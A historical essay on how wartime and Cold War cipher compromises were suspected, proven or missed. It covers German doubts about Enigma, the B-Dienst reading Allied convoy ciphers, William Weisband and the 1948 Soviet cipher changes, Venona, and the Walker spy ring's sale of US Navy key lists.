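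Vice-Admiral Erhard Maertens, who had also handled the 1941 inquiry, again cleared Enigma. According to Weapons and Warfare, he noted that the Allied reports themselves attributed the U-boat positions to direction-finding, and that papers from a French Resistance radio station showed agents were reporting when U-boats sailed. Allied information on two groups of U-boats had also been vague, and he thought codebreaking would have given exact positions. He allowed that the Allies might have captured some cipher material, but thought this would have let them read only some of the messages.

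Maertens's argument from the Allied reports was weak, because the Allies would hardly have named codebreaking as their source in an ordinary report. Direction-finding was a standard cover story, and it misled the Germans who were reading Allied messages. He was also wrong about exact positions, because since November 1941 the Germans had disguised the map references inside their messages, so that AB 1234 might become CD 5678. As Beesly and colleagues explain, Allied analysts could have a complete decrypt and still not know, sometimes for days, which of several places it referred to.

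On 2 February 1943 the Germans recovered a new radar set from a British bomber shot down at Rotterdam. Its wavelength was 9.7 centimetres, which the U-boats' warning receivers could not pick up, so an aircraft could find a surfaced submarine without alerting it. Dönitz concluded that radar explained how the Allies had located U-boats in all but "two or three doubtful cases". He was still uneasy in April, when an Allied report placed five U-boats in an area where none had used its radio for several days, and soon afterwards he dismissed Maertens. Maertens's successor, Ludwig Stummel, had been his chief of staff and gave Dönitz the same assurances.

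In August 1943 German military intelligence passed on a correct report from an agent in the US Navy Department that the Americans were reading the operational orders to U-boats. The naval staff called this "very improbable" in its war diary but ordered another careful check. Meyer writes that the Germans also found that Allied forces had visited every one of their rendezvous between 3 and 31 August. The navy left the question open and preferred to blame radar and treason. It conceded that the Allies had almost certainly read U-boat ciphers for a short time that year, but believed they had managed this only by capturing or buying all the necessary material.

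Ratcliff, in *Search for Security*, argues that the German naval investigators used flawed methods and refused to take rather obvious signs seriously. Meyer is kinder to the Germans, pointing out that from 1943 they behaved as though they knew of a large Allied codebreaking effort, moved secret messages to land lines and couriers where they could, and improved many of their ciphers. The two accounts are largely compatible. The Germans doubted Enigma's security but suspected theft, so they spent most of their effort guarding against stolen keys.

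The navy did not order a proper study of whether a codebreaker could defeat the four-rotor machine without stolen material until 1944. Within a few months, a young lieutenant named Frowein showed that a codebreaker could do so with a short crib (fifty letters, by Meyer's account). He received a decoration, and the navy ordered new rotors, but too late to make a difference.

One precaution against theft did work against codebreakers. In June 1944 the German navy began giving each U-boat its own key, and the Allies solved only two or three of these keys before the surrender. According to the American history, breaking one took as much work as breaking a new month of ordinary traffic, and each key covered only one submarine.

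### How the Allies learned that their convoy cipher was broken

Germany's naval codebreaking service, the B-Dienst, was meanwhile reading Naval Cipher No. 3, which the British, American and Canadian navies used for convoys. Clerks encoded messages with a codebook, then disguised the code groups with numbers from tables. The B-Dienst had a copy of the codebook. The cipher carried so much traffic that different messages often used the same stretch of a table, which created the same weakness as reusing a page of a one-time pad. The B-Dienst could usually read part of the text with three such messages, and sometimes with only two.

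By December 1942 the B-Dienst was reading 80 per cent of the messages it intercepted in this cipher, according to the Naval Historical Society of Australia. Reading them quickly was harder. *Confirmed Cases of Allied Cipher Compromise in 1942*, a British list, shows the information appearing in German messages two to twenty days later, and Rohwer estimates that only 6 to 10 per cent of decrypts in early 1943 arrived in time to be used.

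Weapons and Warfare recounts that the British first learned of the problem from Enigma decrypts in December 1942. The Americans became suspicious on 18 February 1943, when U-boat headquarters rearranged three groups of submarines within half an hour and caught convoy ON 166. Another case followed in March, when the Allies ordered convoy HX 229 to turn due east. At 12.14 the next day, headquarters placed a group of U-boats to meet a convoy heading north-east, but at 18.47 it sent them at high speed to catch an eastbound one, although no U-boat had yet reported seeing the convoy.

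This was suggestive, but it did not prove anything. The Germans also had agents around Gibraltar, and convoys sailed on a regular timetable and sent many routine radio messages. OP-20-G's *German Naval Communication Intelligence*, an account by the US Navy's codebreaking office, describes how its staff finally got proof in May. They decrypted three messages to U-boats hunting convoy HX 237, and then obtained the Allied convoy files and looked for the source. The first message matched a report from the convoy's escort:

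| | Escort's report in Naval Cipher No. 3 | German message to U-boats |
|---|---|---|
| Time of position (GMT) | 21.30, 6 May | 21.30, 6 May |
| Latitude | 43°56′ N | 43°57′ N |
| Longitude | 48°27′ W | 48°25′ W |
| Speed | 9.5 knots | 9.3 knots |

The positions differed slightly because the Germans gave a square on their map and the Americans took its midpoint. A spy or patrol plane was unlikely to have produced the same position for the same minute.

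The Germans had broken their own rules by sending this. A B-Dienst bulletin warned that the enemy would change his ciphers if he learned of its work, and told users to paraphrase anything they passed on by radio. OP-20-G thought that if the Germans had obeyed, the Americans might never have been able to prove their case. The loss came from the messages to U-boats, which the Allies were reading. The B-Dienst also had a much wider readership than Ultra, and the Naval Historical Society of Australia counts 108 numbered copies of its weekly report in November 1941, some of which went as far as Romania. No leak from those copies played a part in the loss.

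The Allies replaced the cipher with Naval Cipher No. 5 on 10 June 1943, less than four weeks after the proof but about six months after the first British warning. They could move quickly after the proof because a new codebook was already being prepared. Even so, OP-20-G counted 22 confirmed or presumed leaks from Allied ciphers between the start of May and the changeover.

The new codebook only partly solved the problem. *Compromise of Allied Codes and Ciphers by German Naval Communication Intelligence*, from the same American history, estimates that the Germans needed five to seven months to make good progress against a new book. Two more leaks came to light in October and November. Bletchley Park had devised a stronger way of disguising the code groups by 1941. The services finished testing it in March 1942, and the Royal Navy had it by the middle of 1943, but the US Navy did not get it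 until 1 January 1944.

### Smith's explanation and the British case

Smith compares the Germans' confidence in Enigma with the US Navy's confidence in its own ciphers between 1967 and 1984, when a spy ring led by John Walker was selling the keys to the Soviet Union. Some American officers had suspicions in the 1970s, but the navy did not seriously question whether its communications were secure. Smith thinks the causes were much the same in both cases, and that people believed their ciphers were secure mainly because they wanted to.

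One cause on his list is that other explanations were available. The Germans could blame radar and spies, and the Americans could blame careless talk on open telephones and patterns in the fleet's movements. The British and Americans had the same difficulty in 1943. When OP-20-G suspected in September that the Germans were reading the new convoy cipher too, the British were unconvinced, because the Germans could have learned a good deal from minor codes. The British accepted it only after another close match in October. Rival explanations can therefore delay a discovery for months, but they did not prevent this one, because the Allies eventually found evidence that those explanations could not account for.

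Cost comes next on his list. Smith calls the expense of replacing the US Navy's systems worldwide "staggering", and Germany would have had to re-equip its forces in the middle of a war. The Allies had an easier task in June 1943 because they could print a book faster than Germany could build thousands of machines. But cheaper improvements were also available to the Germans. Meyer mentions a rotor with adjustable notches, which would have let users vary the points at which one rotor moved the next. A factory was ready to make it in February 1943. The authorities put off the decision because they still thought Enigma secure, so cost was at most a secondary reason for the delay. The 12,000 rotors they eventually ordered were nearly finished when the war ended.

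Smith also notes that the investigators were responsible for the ciphers they were investigating. The German service that examined Dönitz's complaints had issued the ciphers, and the NSA was responsible for the systems that Walker was selling. Such people have an obvious reason to look for other causes first. This is less convincing as a complete explanation because Bletchley Park, which designed British ciphers as well as breaking German ones, still reached the right answer. Independence also had drawbacks, since OP-20-G's Atlantic section, which did not run the convoy cipher, went months without access to the convoy messages it needed for comparison.

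Smith also argues that the Germans failed to notice because their codebreakers had struggled with British codes early in the war and assumed that the British would struggle with theirs. This is doubtful, since the B-Dienst was reading up to 30 per cent of British naval transmissions in the spring of 1940. But the British made a similar mistake, trusting their own codes partly because they found the best Italian ones hard to break. They also wanted to believe that their ciphers were safe, and took the surprise they achieved in North Africa in November 1942 as confirmation.

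So the British shared most of the weaknesses on Smith's list. Their main advantage was that they were reading the enemy's messages and could see their own information repeated in them. The Germans had a similar opportunity until June 1943, but the Allied reports they read pointed to direction-finding, and the Ultra messages were encrypted with one-time pads. This suggests that the precautions around Ultra did more than any peculiar German complacency to keep the Germans from discovering that their messages were being read. But this is only one comparison, and the Allies were also lucky that the Germans quoted a convoy's position so exactly.

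### Secrecy after the war

Britain and the United States kept Ultra secret for almost three decades after Germany surrendered. The usual explanation is that other governments still used rotor machines, and they would have learned from an account of Bletchley Park that they should stop. Germany itself was a smaller concern. Meyer notes that West Germany did not bring Enigma back, and that its foreign ministry chose a more secure machine.

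Habit probably also played a part. Wartime doctrine was that any enemy knowledge of a codebreaking success would destroy it, much as Marshall had told Dewey. Enigma stayed readable to the end, so Allied officials tended to conclude the doctrine was right. Meyer thought this was poor reasoning, because the Germans had learned of the Polish success in 1939 and the Allies had still read Enigma for more than five years.

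Because the codebreaking was kept secret, historians of the Atlantic war were missing one of the main causes of what happened. It stayed secret even after Stephen Roskill published a book in 1959 about the British capture of U-110, which had an Enigma machine on board. When Winterbotham's book appeared in 1974, many readers overestimated the codebreaking and supposed that the Allies had known every German move in advance. Beesly and colleagues were still trying to correct that impression three years later. German accounts needed revision too. Rohwer (1979) lists among them his own 1960 study of the U-boat war and Dönitz's memoirs, which still lacked the correction in their fifth edition of 1975.

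## A spy among the codebreakers: the Soviet cipher changes of 1948

In 1943 an agent in Washington told Germany that the Americans were reading its orders to U-boats, but the German navy kept using Enigma. A few years later the Soviet Union acted on reports from a better-placed agent, William Weisband, a Russian linguist at Arlington Hall, the US Army's codebreaking center in Virginia. In 1948 the Soviet armed forces, police and industry changed their ciphers, and the Americans and British lost access to nearly all the high-level Soviet messages they had been reading.

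### What the Allies could read

In the summer of 1945 British and American codebreakers agreed to attack Soviet ciphers together, as they had German ones. They called the project Bourbon. The British supplied much of the codebreaking skill and the Americans most of the processing capacity, as Johnson (1995) recounts in *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989*. They also questioned captured German codebreakers about Soviet systems and used what had been learned from Japanese messages about Japan's attack on the same systems.

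By early 1948 the Army Security Agency, which ran Arlington Hall, had broken messages of the Soviet armed forces, police and industry. *The Korean War* (Hatch and Benson, 2000) compares this success with the best codebreaking of the Second World War. The United States had few aerial photographs of the Soviet Union and almost no agents there, so officials hoped that Bourbon, the effort to break Soviet ciphers, would give them a second Ultra.

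In December 1947 the army and navy already had 675 people in Washington working on Soviet traffic, about a quarter of their codebreaking staff there, and British listening stations supplied most of the raw messages. These details come from NSA's *Beyond BOURBON* (1995), a secret history by Michael Peterson that the agency released in 2017 with long passages blacked out.

### The legend of Black Friday

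American codebreakers called the loss Black Friday. Coldspur's *Inkblots and Bullet Holes* repeats the usual story that the Soviet Union overhauled its encryption systems and radio procedures all at once on Friday 29 October 1948.

Johnson applies the name "Black Friday" to a different date, 25 August 1948, although that was a Wednesday. On that day the Army Security Agency intercepted an order from the chief of the Soviet general staff, telling a large number of recipients to send enciphered messages only by land line. The radio links then went off the air one by one and came back with new ciphers and procedures.

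Robert Benson and John Schindler re-examined the case for NSA's counterintelligence staff and found that the Soviet systems were lost gradually, not on a single day. Their 2003 paper, republished by Top Secret Umbra as *The Greatest Intelligence Disaster in U.S. History*, describes losses that began in the middle of 1948 and continued for months, until all five top-secret systems had gone. Hatch and Benson add that none of the five went silent at the end of a week. The August order fits this account well enough as one of several steps, but the October date fits badly because the US Navy was already trying to explain the losses in a memorandum of 26 October.

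A single coordinated change would have needed months of preparation, since every user must have the new machines or books before the old ones go out of use. If Moscow was fixing systems as it learned they were insecure, one would expect a gradual change, although routine improvements might look much the same to an eavesdropper.

### The linguist at Arlington Hall

Weisband told the army that he was born in Egypt in 1908 to Russian parents, but Benson and Schindler write that he was born in Russia. Soviet records that became available in the 1990s date his recruitment to 1934. He worked as a courier in New York, and in 1941 and 1942 he handled an agent in California, Jones Orin York, who photographed papers from the aircraft industry. At their first meeting, each man produced half of a torn photograph of Shirley Temple.

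Weisband joined the US Army in September 1942, served in the Mediterranean and was transferred to Arlington Hall in 1944. A predecessor of the KGB resumed contact with him in February 1945. He stayed on at Arlington Hall as a civilian after the war.

Weisband advised several teams on Russian, which gave him a reason to visit all of them. Colleagues remembered him pacing "like a floor-walker in a department store". He got his name on distribution lists for documents that had nothing to do with his section. The codebreaker Cecil Phillips, quoted in Gonzalez's *William Weisband* (2020), recalled that Weisband liked to sit near the boss's secretary, who "typed everything we did of any importance". He also gambled, spent freely on his friends and sometimes called the Russians "we", but he was popular and nobody made much of it.

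According to a KGB memorandum, he supplied a large quantity of documents on American codebreaking over the course of a year. From these the KGB learned that the Americans had found out where Soviet forces were stationed, how much various industries could produce, and what was happening in atomic research. The memorandum says that Soviet security services then took "a number of defensive measures", after which the Americans deciphered much less.

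Historians disagree about the memorandum's date, which affects what the document can prove. Benson and Schindler give 1948, and Gonzalez gives 1949. Spartacus Educational's *William Weisband* puts it in February 1948, before the main losses. A later date fits the contents better, because the writer already reported a considerable fall in American decryption.

### A warning that endangers its source

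In July 1948 Weisband asked his KGB handler to tell Moscow not to change its ciphers so fast. He was afraid the Americans would notice and start looking for a spy.

A state that learns from a spy that its ciphers are insecure has to decide how quickly to replace them. If it changes them all at once, the enemy loses access to the most messages but may well guess that there was a leak. A slow replacement can pass for routine maintenance, but the enemy keeps reading the old ciphers in the meantime. Commanders who used Ultra could sometimes leave a target alone to protect their source, but the Soviet authorities had less room for restraint because their own forces' messages were at risk.

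Moscow's interests also differed from its agent's. Moscow gained from every week it cut from the process, while Weisband carried most of the personal risk. If Johnson's date for the land-line order is right, Moscow issued it the month after Weisband asked for more caution. He also asked for asylum in the Soviet Union, but Moscow didn't agree until April 1950, when it was too late.

He was right that the changes would arouse suspicion. By 1950, General Carter Clarke, then head of the Army Security Agency, had expected for two years to hear that there was a spy in the organization. In January 1949 the board that supervised American signals intelligence assumed there was a leak and approved new rules. It ordered the agencies to separate their teams as far as they could without seriously harming the work, and to write separate progress reports for each field. People with a clearance would no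 longer be entitled to learn about successes they did not need to know about for their own jobs. The rules were aimed at the kind of wandering that Weisband did, but he was not identified and kept his job for another sixteen months.

The cipher changes put the Americans on guard, but the FBI found Weisband through his work as a courier before he joined the army. On 10 April 1950 York admitted to FBI agents that he had spied for the KGB and named Weisband as his former handler. By coincidence, Weisband met the KGB for the last time the same day and collected almost $1,700. The Armed Forces Security Agency (AFSA), which had taken over most of Arlington Hall's codebreakers in 1949 and now employed Weisband, suspended him on 12 May.

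Weisband denied everything. In July he appeared before a grand jury in Los Angeles that was investigating Communist activity, failed to return when ordered, and spent a year in prison for contempt of court. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage. Gonzalez explains that the government feared a trial would expose more secrets, and in 1950 it did not want the public to know that it broke codes at all. It also had little evidence. York could describe what Weisband had done in California, but the FBI never established what he had passed from Arlington Hall. Weisband died in 1967, about a week before a KGB officer came to his house in Virginia with a satchel of cash to reward him.

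### Other explanations

The American board had discussed the losses on 16 November 1948, soon after they occurred. Its British counterpart had sent four possible explanations: preparations for war, a methodical drive to improve security, a temporary shutdown to repair defects, and a leak. The British had ruled out only the first.

The two American codebreaking chiefs disagreed about why the Soviets had changed their ciphers. Colonel Harold Hayes of the army was strongly inclined to believe there had been a leak. Captain Joseph Wenger of the navy thought a planned security programme more probable, though he could not rule out other explanations. A navy memorandum argued that the Soviets could have begun such a programme without knowing of Allied successes, but had probably speeded it up after noticing outward signs of Allied interest. Hayes was probably right about the leak, but he had not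 recognized Weisband as the likely source. Colleagues told the FBI that Hayes was a friend of Weisband's and had arranged his transfer to Arlington Hall.

Moscow had other reasons to worry about its ciphers. Johnson suggests that the Soviets may have questioned captured German codebreakers as carefully as the Allies did. In February 1945 the Office of Strategic Services returned some Soviet codebooks it had bought from the Finns, so Moscow knew that these had been in foreign hands. Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected that September. A few months before the end of the war, somebody who claimed White House authority had told Clarke to stop work on Soviet ciphers, which suggests that knowledge of the programme had spread further than it should have. These events help explain why the Soviet Union wanted better ciphers, but they explain the 1948 changes less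 well, because they all date from around 1945 and the Allies made most of their progress afterwards.

Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer who spied for Moscow, is a more serious alternative suspect. He had received reports based on British decrypts, and Peterson concludes that Philby or Weisband, or both, probably revealed the Allied successes. Johnson points out that Philby and his fellow spies Guy Burgess and Donald Maclean knew the outlines of the attack on Soviet ciphers but not the technical details. Philby also spent 1947 to 1949 in Istanbul, far from the codebreakers. He could have warned Moscow that some of its ciphers were insecure, but he was poorly placed to say which ones, whereas Weisband worked in the building where people were breaking them.

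The KGB memorandum is the best evidence against Weisband because it is a Soviet account of Soviet decisions. It should still be read with some caution, since intelligence services like to take credit for their agents' work and the released passage names no cipher. Benson and Schindler regard his guilt as beyond doubt and hold him responsible for the disaster. NSA's *The Days of BOURBON*, a short article from around the agency's fiftieth anniversary, says only that he was "probably" responsible. Most likely, the Soviets already meant to improve their ciphers, and Weisband's documents showed them where to begin and led them to act sooner. Nobody knows how long the Allies would have kept their access without him.

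If the new ciphers closed the particular weaknesses that the Allies had been exploiting, that would point strongly to somebody with inside knowledge. A general strengthening would fit Wenger's theory better. NSA has not released the details needed to tell which it was. In Peterson's history it blacked out the sections on individual ciphers and left only their headings, among them "So Long, Lost LONGFELLOW". It also removed the description of Black Friday from *The Days of BOURBON*. Johnson writes that there was evidence the Soviets understood their vulnerabilities, but he does not describe that evidence.

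### Why Venona kept producing results

Weisband also betrayed Venona, but this helped the Soviet Union much less. Venona was the American effort to decrypt telegrams that Soviet diplomats, trade officials and intelligence officers had enciphered with duplicated pages from one-time pads. Weisband was not on the project, but he looked over the shoulder of Meredith Gardner, its leading linguist, as Gardner extracted a list of atomic scientists from a KGB telegram of December 1944. Yuri Modin, a former KGB officer, later confirmed that Weisband had reported this to Moscow.

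The Americans had begun by looking for duplicate pad pages. Lieutenant Richard Hallock had his section run the beginnings and endings of about 5,000 telegrams through punched-card machines to see whether any had been enciphered with the same digits. The section found the first signs of reuse in October 1943 and its first usable pair of messages a year later. It never found more than two messages enciphered with the same page, which made the work extremely slow.

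Gardner then had to reconstruct the underlying codebook. When a foreign name was not in the book, Soviet clerks spelled it out, with one code group before the spelling and another after it. Once Gardner had identified these groups, "spell" and "end spell", he knew where to look for names, which gave him many of his early breaks. He read part of the list of scientists in December 1946. In 1948 the FBI gave him a stack of uncoded messages with their enciphered versions, which its agents had stolen from a Soviet trading company in New York in 1944. He could match these to telegrams in the files and work out what code groups meant. Venona was therefore making progress in the same year that the Allies lost access to the military ciphers.

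Once Moscow knew about the duplicated pads, it could stop issuing them. It was slow to do so everywhere, and according to Coldspur the Soviet embassy in Canberra was still using faulty pads in 1948. Moscow could not protect the telegrams it had already sent, because the commercial cable companies that carried them out of New York had given copies to the US Army. Most of the telegrams that Gardner and his colleagues read dated from 1944 and 1945, and they read them mainly in the late 1940s and early 1950s. The work continued until 1980, by which time, according to the CIA, Western services had read at least part of more than 2,900 telegrams. Each translation took roughly a year of one person's time.

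These old telegrams were still worth reading because an agent who had reported to Moscow in 1944 might well still be in a sensitive job five years later, when military orders from that year were no longer useful. One 1944 telegram, which Gardner had translated in 1948, contained a passage from a report by Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team that had worked on the atomic bomb. It became more urgent when the Soviet Union exploded an atomic bomb in 1949. Fuchs confessed, and the trail from him led to Harry Gold, his contact in America, and then to Julius Rosenberg.

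Advance knowledge did let Moscow limit the damage in one way, by warning its agents. In 1949 Philby went to Washington, where he worked with the Americans on Venona and could watch the investigators get closer to identifying Maclean as the agent with the cover name Homer. In 1951 Philby warned Maclean, who escaped to Moscow with Burgess. As a result, the Americans soon suspected Philby too and he had to resign, which was a serious loss for the KGB. It was the same trade-off that Weisband had worried about, except that Moscow was now using one agent to protect another.

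The stored telegrams also seem to have exposed Weisband. Johnson writes that in 1949 an agent identified through Venona led the FBI to a second, and that the chain eventually reached somebody who named Weisband. The files also held three telegrams about Weisband himself, under the cover name Zveno, or "link". The codebreakers did not finish translating them until long after he had left, and realized they were about him only in the 1990s.

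### What replaced the lost ciphers

The Americans responded partly by moving people to sources that did not need codebreaking. According to Peterson, the number of American cryptanalysts working on Soviet traffic fell slightly between December 1947 and December 1948, from 269 to 256, because after the losses they had only backlogs to finish. Over the same year, the number of traffic analysts rose by half, to 156, and the number of Russian linguists rose by 131 per cent.

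Many of the new linguists read telegrams that were not in cipher. Soviet ministries, research institutes and factories sent one another huge numbers of these, often by radioprinter, a kind of teleprinter that worked over radio. The US Army and Navy had just over $200,000 to develop equipment to intercept radioprinter messages, and engineers built the receivers in the basement of Arlington Hall. From January 1948 the army put names, job titles and addresses from the telegrams onto index cards. Single cards were rarely exciting, but together they gave analysts a picture of how the Soviet economy was organized. In July the British learned of a new airfield this way.

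This was only partly a reaction to the losses. The British had had a section for plain-language traffic in London since September 1946, and they proposed a joint effort with the Americans in April 1948, before the main cipher changes. The losses made this work more important.

Moscow also knew about this work. The KGB memorandum lists the analysis of "open radio-correspondence" among the activities that Weisband had revealed, yet the Soviets kept sending the telegrams, and in 1949 the US Navy had sixty-seven linguists reading them. The most likely reason is that acting on Weisband's warning would have cost too much. Every factory and ministry in the country would have needed ciphers and trained clerks, and each telegram gave away very little.

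Traffic analysis also improved. Analysts could work out which Soviet air-defence stations were subordinate to which, and in Europe they learned of many Russian flights within a few hours of the flights being scheduled. Such methods let them follow what Soviet forces were doing fairly well, but they had much less chance of learning what the commanders were planning.

### Korea, and the time it took to recover

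North Korea's invasion of the South on 25 June 1950 took Washington by surprise, and Gonzalez blames Weisband for this. She argues that the Soviet Union supplied most of North Korea's equipment, so decrypts like those available before the 1948 cipher changes would probably have revealed the shipments and given the United States time to act, perhaps even to avoid the war.

This is possible, but other causes were at least as important. Korea shared fifteenth place with Japan on the second of Washington's two lists of intelligence priorities. American stations had picked up some North Korean messages in 1949 because North Korean operators used Soviet radio procedures, but stopped listening once they learned the senders were not Soviet. About two hundred unprocessed messages were waiting at AFSA when the war began. Johnson adds that the agency had no Korean dictionary or typewriter. NSA's *SIGINT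 and the Pusan Perimeter* explains that budget cuts had made the shortages worse.

The traffic that the Americans could still read had also contained some hints. From February 1950, large shipments of bandages and medicines went from the Soviet Union to North Korea and Manchuria, and a Soviet listening network near Vladivostok focused much more on South Korea. Hatch and Benson think these hints made sense only in hindsight. If AFSA missed a warning in shipments of medicine, it might also have missed one in shipments of tanks, though tanks would have been harder to overlook.

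AFSA went back through its unprocessed intercepts in 1952 and found no message that would have predicted the invasion. This is good evidence that nobody had missed a warning in the files. But the search could not reveal what was in the Soviet military messages that AFSA could no longer decipher, or in those that had moved to land lines and were never intercepted, so it cannot settle whether Gonzalez is right.

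The North Korean ciphers were much easier to break than the Soviet ones. AFSA began reading them within about a month of the invasion, and on 26 July it decrypted much of the plan for an attack on Taegu. General Walton Walker received the information the day before the attack and moved his troops to meet it. The Americans had lacked intelligence on North Korea mainly because they had not looked for it, and extra staff soon fixed this.

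Adding staff did not restore the ability to read Soviet ciphers. In 1952 a committee led by the New York lawyer George Brownell reported a "sharp decline" in success against the main target compared with the war years. It blamed better foreign ciphers, the loss of experienced people and rivalry between the American services. Its report led to the creation of NSA that November. By then the damage had lasted about four years. NSA acknowledges later successes against the Soviet Union in *The Days of BOURBON* but has blacked out the details.

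## Spies who sold the keys: the Walker ring

John Walker, a US Navy radio specialist, gave Moscow the means to read American ciphers, whereas Weisband had told it which of its own ciphers the Americans could read. From October 1967 Walker sold the Soviet Union key lists for the Navy's cipher machines, and he later passed on lists that his friend Jerry Whitworth had copied. With the right key, Soviet codebreakers could decipher a message just as the receiving ship did, without finding a weakness in the machines. The FBI arrested Walker in May 1985, after his former wife reported him.

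### Machines designed to survive capture

The ring sold keys for several machines, including the KL-47, the KW-7 and the KWR-37. The KL-47 was the Navy's version of the KL-7, a rotor machine that American forces began using in 1953. According to *History of the TSEC/KL-7 ADONIS & POLLUX* (Rijmenants, 2022), the KL-7 had eight rotors with 36 contacts each. It used 26 for letters and looped the other ten back to the start, so a letter could pass through the rotors up to ten times before the machine printed it. The rotors also moved much less regularly than Enigma's.

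The KW-7 was an electronic machine that sat between a teleprinter and the radio and encrypted messages as the operator typed. Ships used it to exchange messages with one another and with the shore. The teleprinter turned each character into five bits, and the KW-7 combined them with a stream of bits generated from its key. A receiving machine with the same key generated the same stream and removed it to recover the message. On the original model, the operator set the key each day by plugging thirty cables into thirty sockets in the order on the key list (Crypto Museum, *KW-7*). There are about 2.7 × 10³² such orders (30 × 29 × 28 × … × 1), so a codebreaker who tested a trillion every second would need more than eight trillion years to try them all, though he might find a shortcut.

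The KWR-37 received the fleet broadcast, which carried orders from shore to ships at sea. According to Proc's *KWR-37 (JASON)*, the shore station transmitted for 23 hours and 55 minutes a day, whether or not it had messages to send, so an eavesdropper could not tell when the Navy was busy. A sailor set the key each day by inserting a new punched card.

The KL-7's designers expected the Soviet Union to get one eventually, because the United States planned to share the machine with its NATO allies. They therefore followed Kerckhoffs's principle, an old rule that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The KW-7 followed the same rule. This makes sense because a navy can change a key overnight, but replacing the about 38,000 KW-7s that were built would take years.

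The drawback is that all the security then depends on the key list. Someone who has the machine and the day's key can read everything that the intended receiver can. The theft may also go unnoticed, because a spy can photograph the list and leave it in the safe. When an enemy captures a machine, its owner usually finds out and changes the keys.

### From the safe to Moscow

Suppose Walker was in charge of the KW-7 key list for 1 March. That day, American ships and shore stations used it to set their machines, and Soviet listening posts recorded the enciphered messages but could not read them. The key expired at midnight, and Walker had seventy-two hours to destroy the list, but he copied it first. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2010), while working in Norfolk, Virginia, he used his status as an official courier to take papers out of headquarters and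 photographed them in his room with a miniature camera from the KGB.

He kept the film until his next dead drop, when he would leave it at an agreed spot for his contact to collect later, so that they did not have to meet. A KGB officer, Oleg Kalugin, had spent weeks driving around Washington to find suitable places. At first the package had to fit into a soda can. Once the film reached Moscow, technicians could set up a KW-7 with the key for 1 March and use it to decrypt the recorded messages.

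The KGB planned only two drops a year. If the next drop was on 1 June, the messages would be three months old before the key left the United States. With drops six months apart, the delay in handing over an expired key would average three months and be six at most.

The Navy's records could not reveal the theft. They correctly showed that a key list had arrived and that Walker had held and then destroyed it. An inspector who counts a list's pages will get the same number after a spy has photographed it. Major Laura Heath studied the case in a 2005 master's thesis for the US Army Command and General Staff College. Its abstract, reprinted in *John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System* (Schneier, 2009), describes the audits as "incapable, even in theory, of detecting illicit copying".

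Heath also blames hasty background checks, the large number of people with access to keys, and the division of responsibility among many organizations. Walker's case supports her point about background checks, because he forged the papers showing that the Navy had renewed his security clearance. Former radiomen commenting on a post by Schneier (2005) objected that she had confused two machines, because the fleet broadcast used the KW-37 and not the KW-7, as she had written. One of them accepted that her argument about security still held, since Walker had also sold the KW-37's keys.

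### Walker and Whitworth

Walker joined the Navy in 1955 and ran the radio room of a nuclear missile submarine before he moved to the Atlantic submarine force's headquarters in Norfolk. By 1967 he was short of money, partly because of a bar he had opened in South Carolina. In October he took a list of the next month's KL-47 settings, drove to Washington and walked into the Soviet embassy.

The KGB distrusted volunteers, especially at a building that the FBI was watching. But Boris Solomatin, its station chief, already had some NSA papers from another spy, and their markings and format matched those on Walker's list. He talked to Walker alone for two hours and gave him a few thousand dollars. (Some accounts date Walker's first contact to December 1967 or to 1968, but Walker, Solomatin and Kalugin all gave October 1967.)

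Walker's access to secrets depended on where the Navy sent him. In a training job in San Diego, he saw fewer secrets and had to smuggle papers out of a classified library past Marine guards. He then served on the supply ship *Niagara Falls* in the western Pacific, far from his dead drops. To make one drop in 1972, he flew from Vietnam to the United States, briefly visited his family as cover, and rejoined his ship in Hong Kong.

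Walker recruited Whitworth, another radioman, in the early 1970s; Smith thinks it may have been as early as 1971, while Rijmenants gives 1973. Whitworth was spying by the summer of 1975. Walker retired from the Navy the next year and delivered Whitworth's material to the KGB. Whitworth took over Walker's old post on the *Niagara Falls*, where he may have gathered his best material. He found it harder to photograph papers at his next post, a communications centre in Alameda, California, so Walker bought him a van that he could park near the office and work in. Whitworth supplied keys for cipher machines including the KW-7, the KWR-37 and the KL-47.

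In the summer of 1977 Walker met a KGB officer in Casablanca, who criticized him for bringing in another person. Walker agreed to recruit nobody else, but in 1983 he recruited his son Michael, a clerk on the aircraft carrier *Nimitz*, who copied more than 1,500 documents. Walker's older brother Arthur, who worked for a defence contractor, provided repair records and damage-control manuals.

Neither relative had a job like Whitworth's, and there is no sign that they supplied keys. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Whitworth left the Navy in October 1983 and took a foot-high stack of documents to sell later. The supply of new keys therefore probably stopped about a year and a half before the FBI arrested anyone.

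### The capture of USS *Pueblo*

Walker delivered his first KW-7 key list in early January 1968. On 23 January North Korean forces seized USS *Pueblo*, an American spy ship with two KW-7s on board. The crew had apparently wrecked one, and had pulled the circuit boards out of the other and thrown them against a wall, but doubted that the boards had broken. Within two days an aircraft left North Korea for Moscow with almost 800 pounds of cargo, presumably from the ship. The KGB soon sent experts to the port where the North Koreans were holding the *Pueblo*.

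The Americans responded as the machines' designers had intended. The Navy stopped using the KL-47 until NSA had distributed new key lists, and KWR-37 users worldwide changed their cards. A damage assessment of February 1969 assumed that the North Koreans had repaired the second KW-7 and told the Soviet Union what they had learned. It did not regard this as a threat to American messages, because the Soviets would still need the keys. That reasoning was sound, but Walker was selling them the keys, and he presumably handled some of the replacement lists too.

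Crypto Museum reports Kalugin's claim that the Soviets asked North Korea to capture the ship because they wanted a machine to use with Walker's keys. This is possible but unproven. Kalugin managed Walker's case at the time, so he may well have known, and the dates fit. But only about three weeks passed between the delivery and the capture, which is little time to plan an attack on an American ship through another government. The Soviets also had other ways to get a KW-7. American forces had already lost intact ones in Vietnam, which almost certainly ended up in Soviet hands, and Solomatin said that Walker and Whitworth supplied drawings from which the KGB built a working copy. The Soviets therefore had less reason to want the ship captured, though the KGB may have wanted a machine sooner than it could build one.

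### What the Soviet Union read

Vitaly Yurchenko, a KGB officer who defected in the summer of 1985, told the FBI that Walker's material had let the KGB decipher over a million messages. Smith thinks the KGB could have deciphered many more. But Yurchenko's figure was probably second-hand, because he had not worked on the case. The KGB had told him about it only so that he could investigate how the FBI had caught Walker.

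In 1994 a Russian who said he had run the deciphering described a much smaller operation, with twenty-five people and a low daily output. His account is closer than it seems to Yurchenko's figure of a million messages over seventeen years, which works out to about 160 a day, or roughly six per person. That seems manageable for staff who already had the keys. The Russian's account is harder to reconcile with Yurchenko's further claim that thousands of people worked on the messages.

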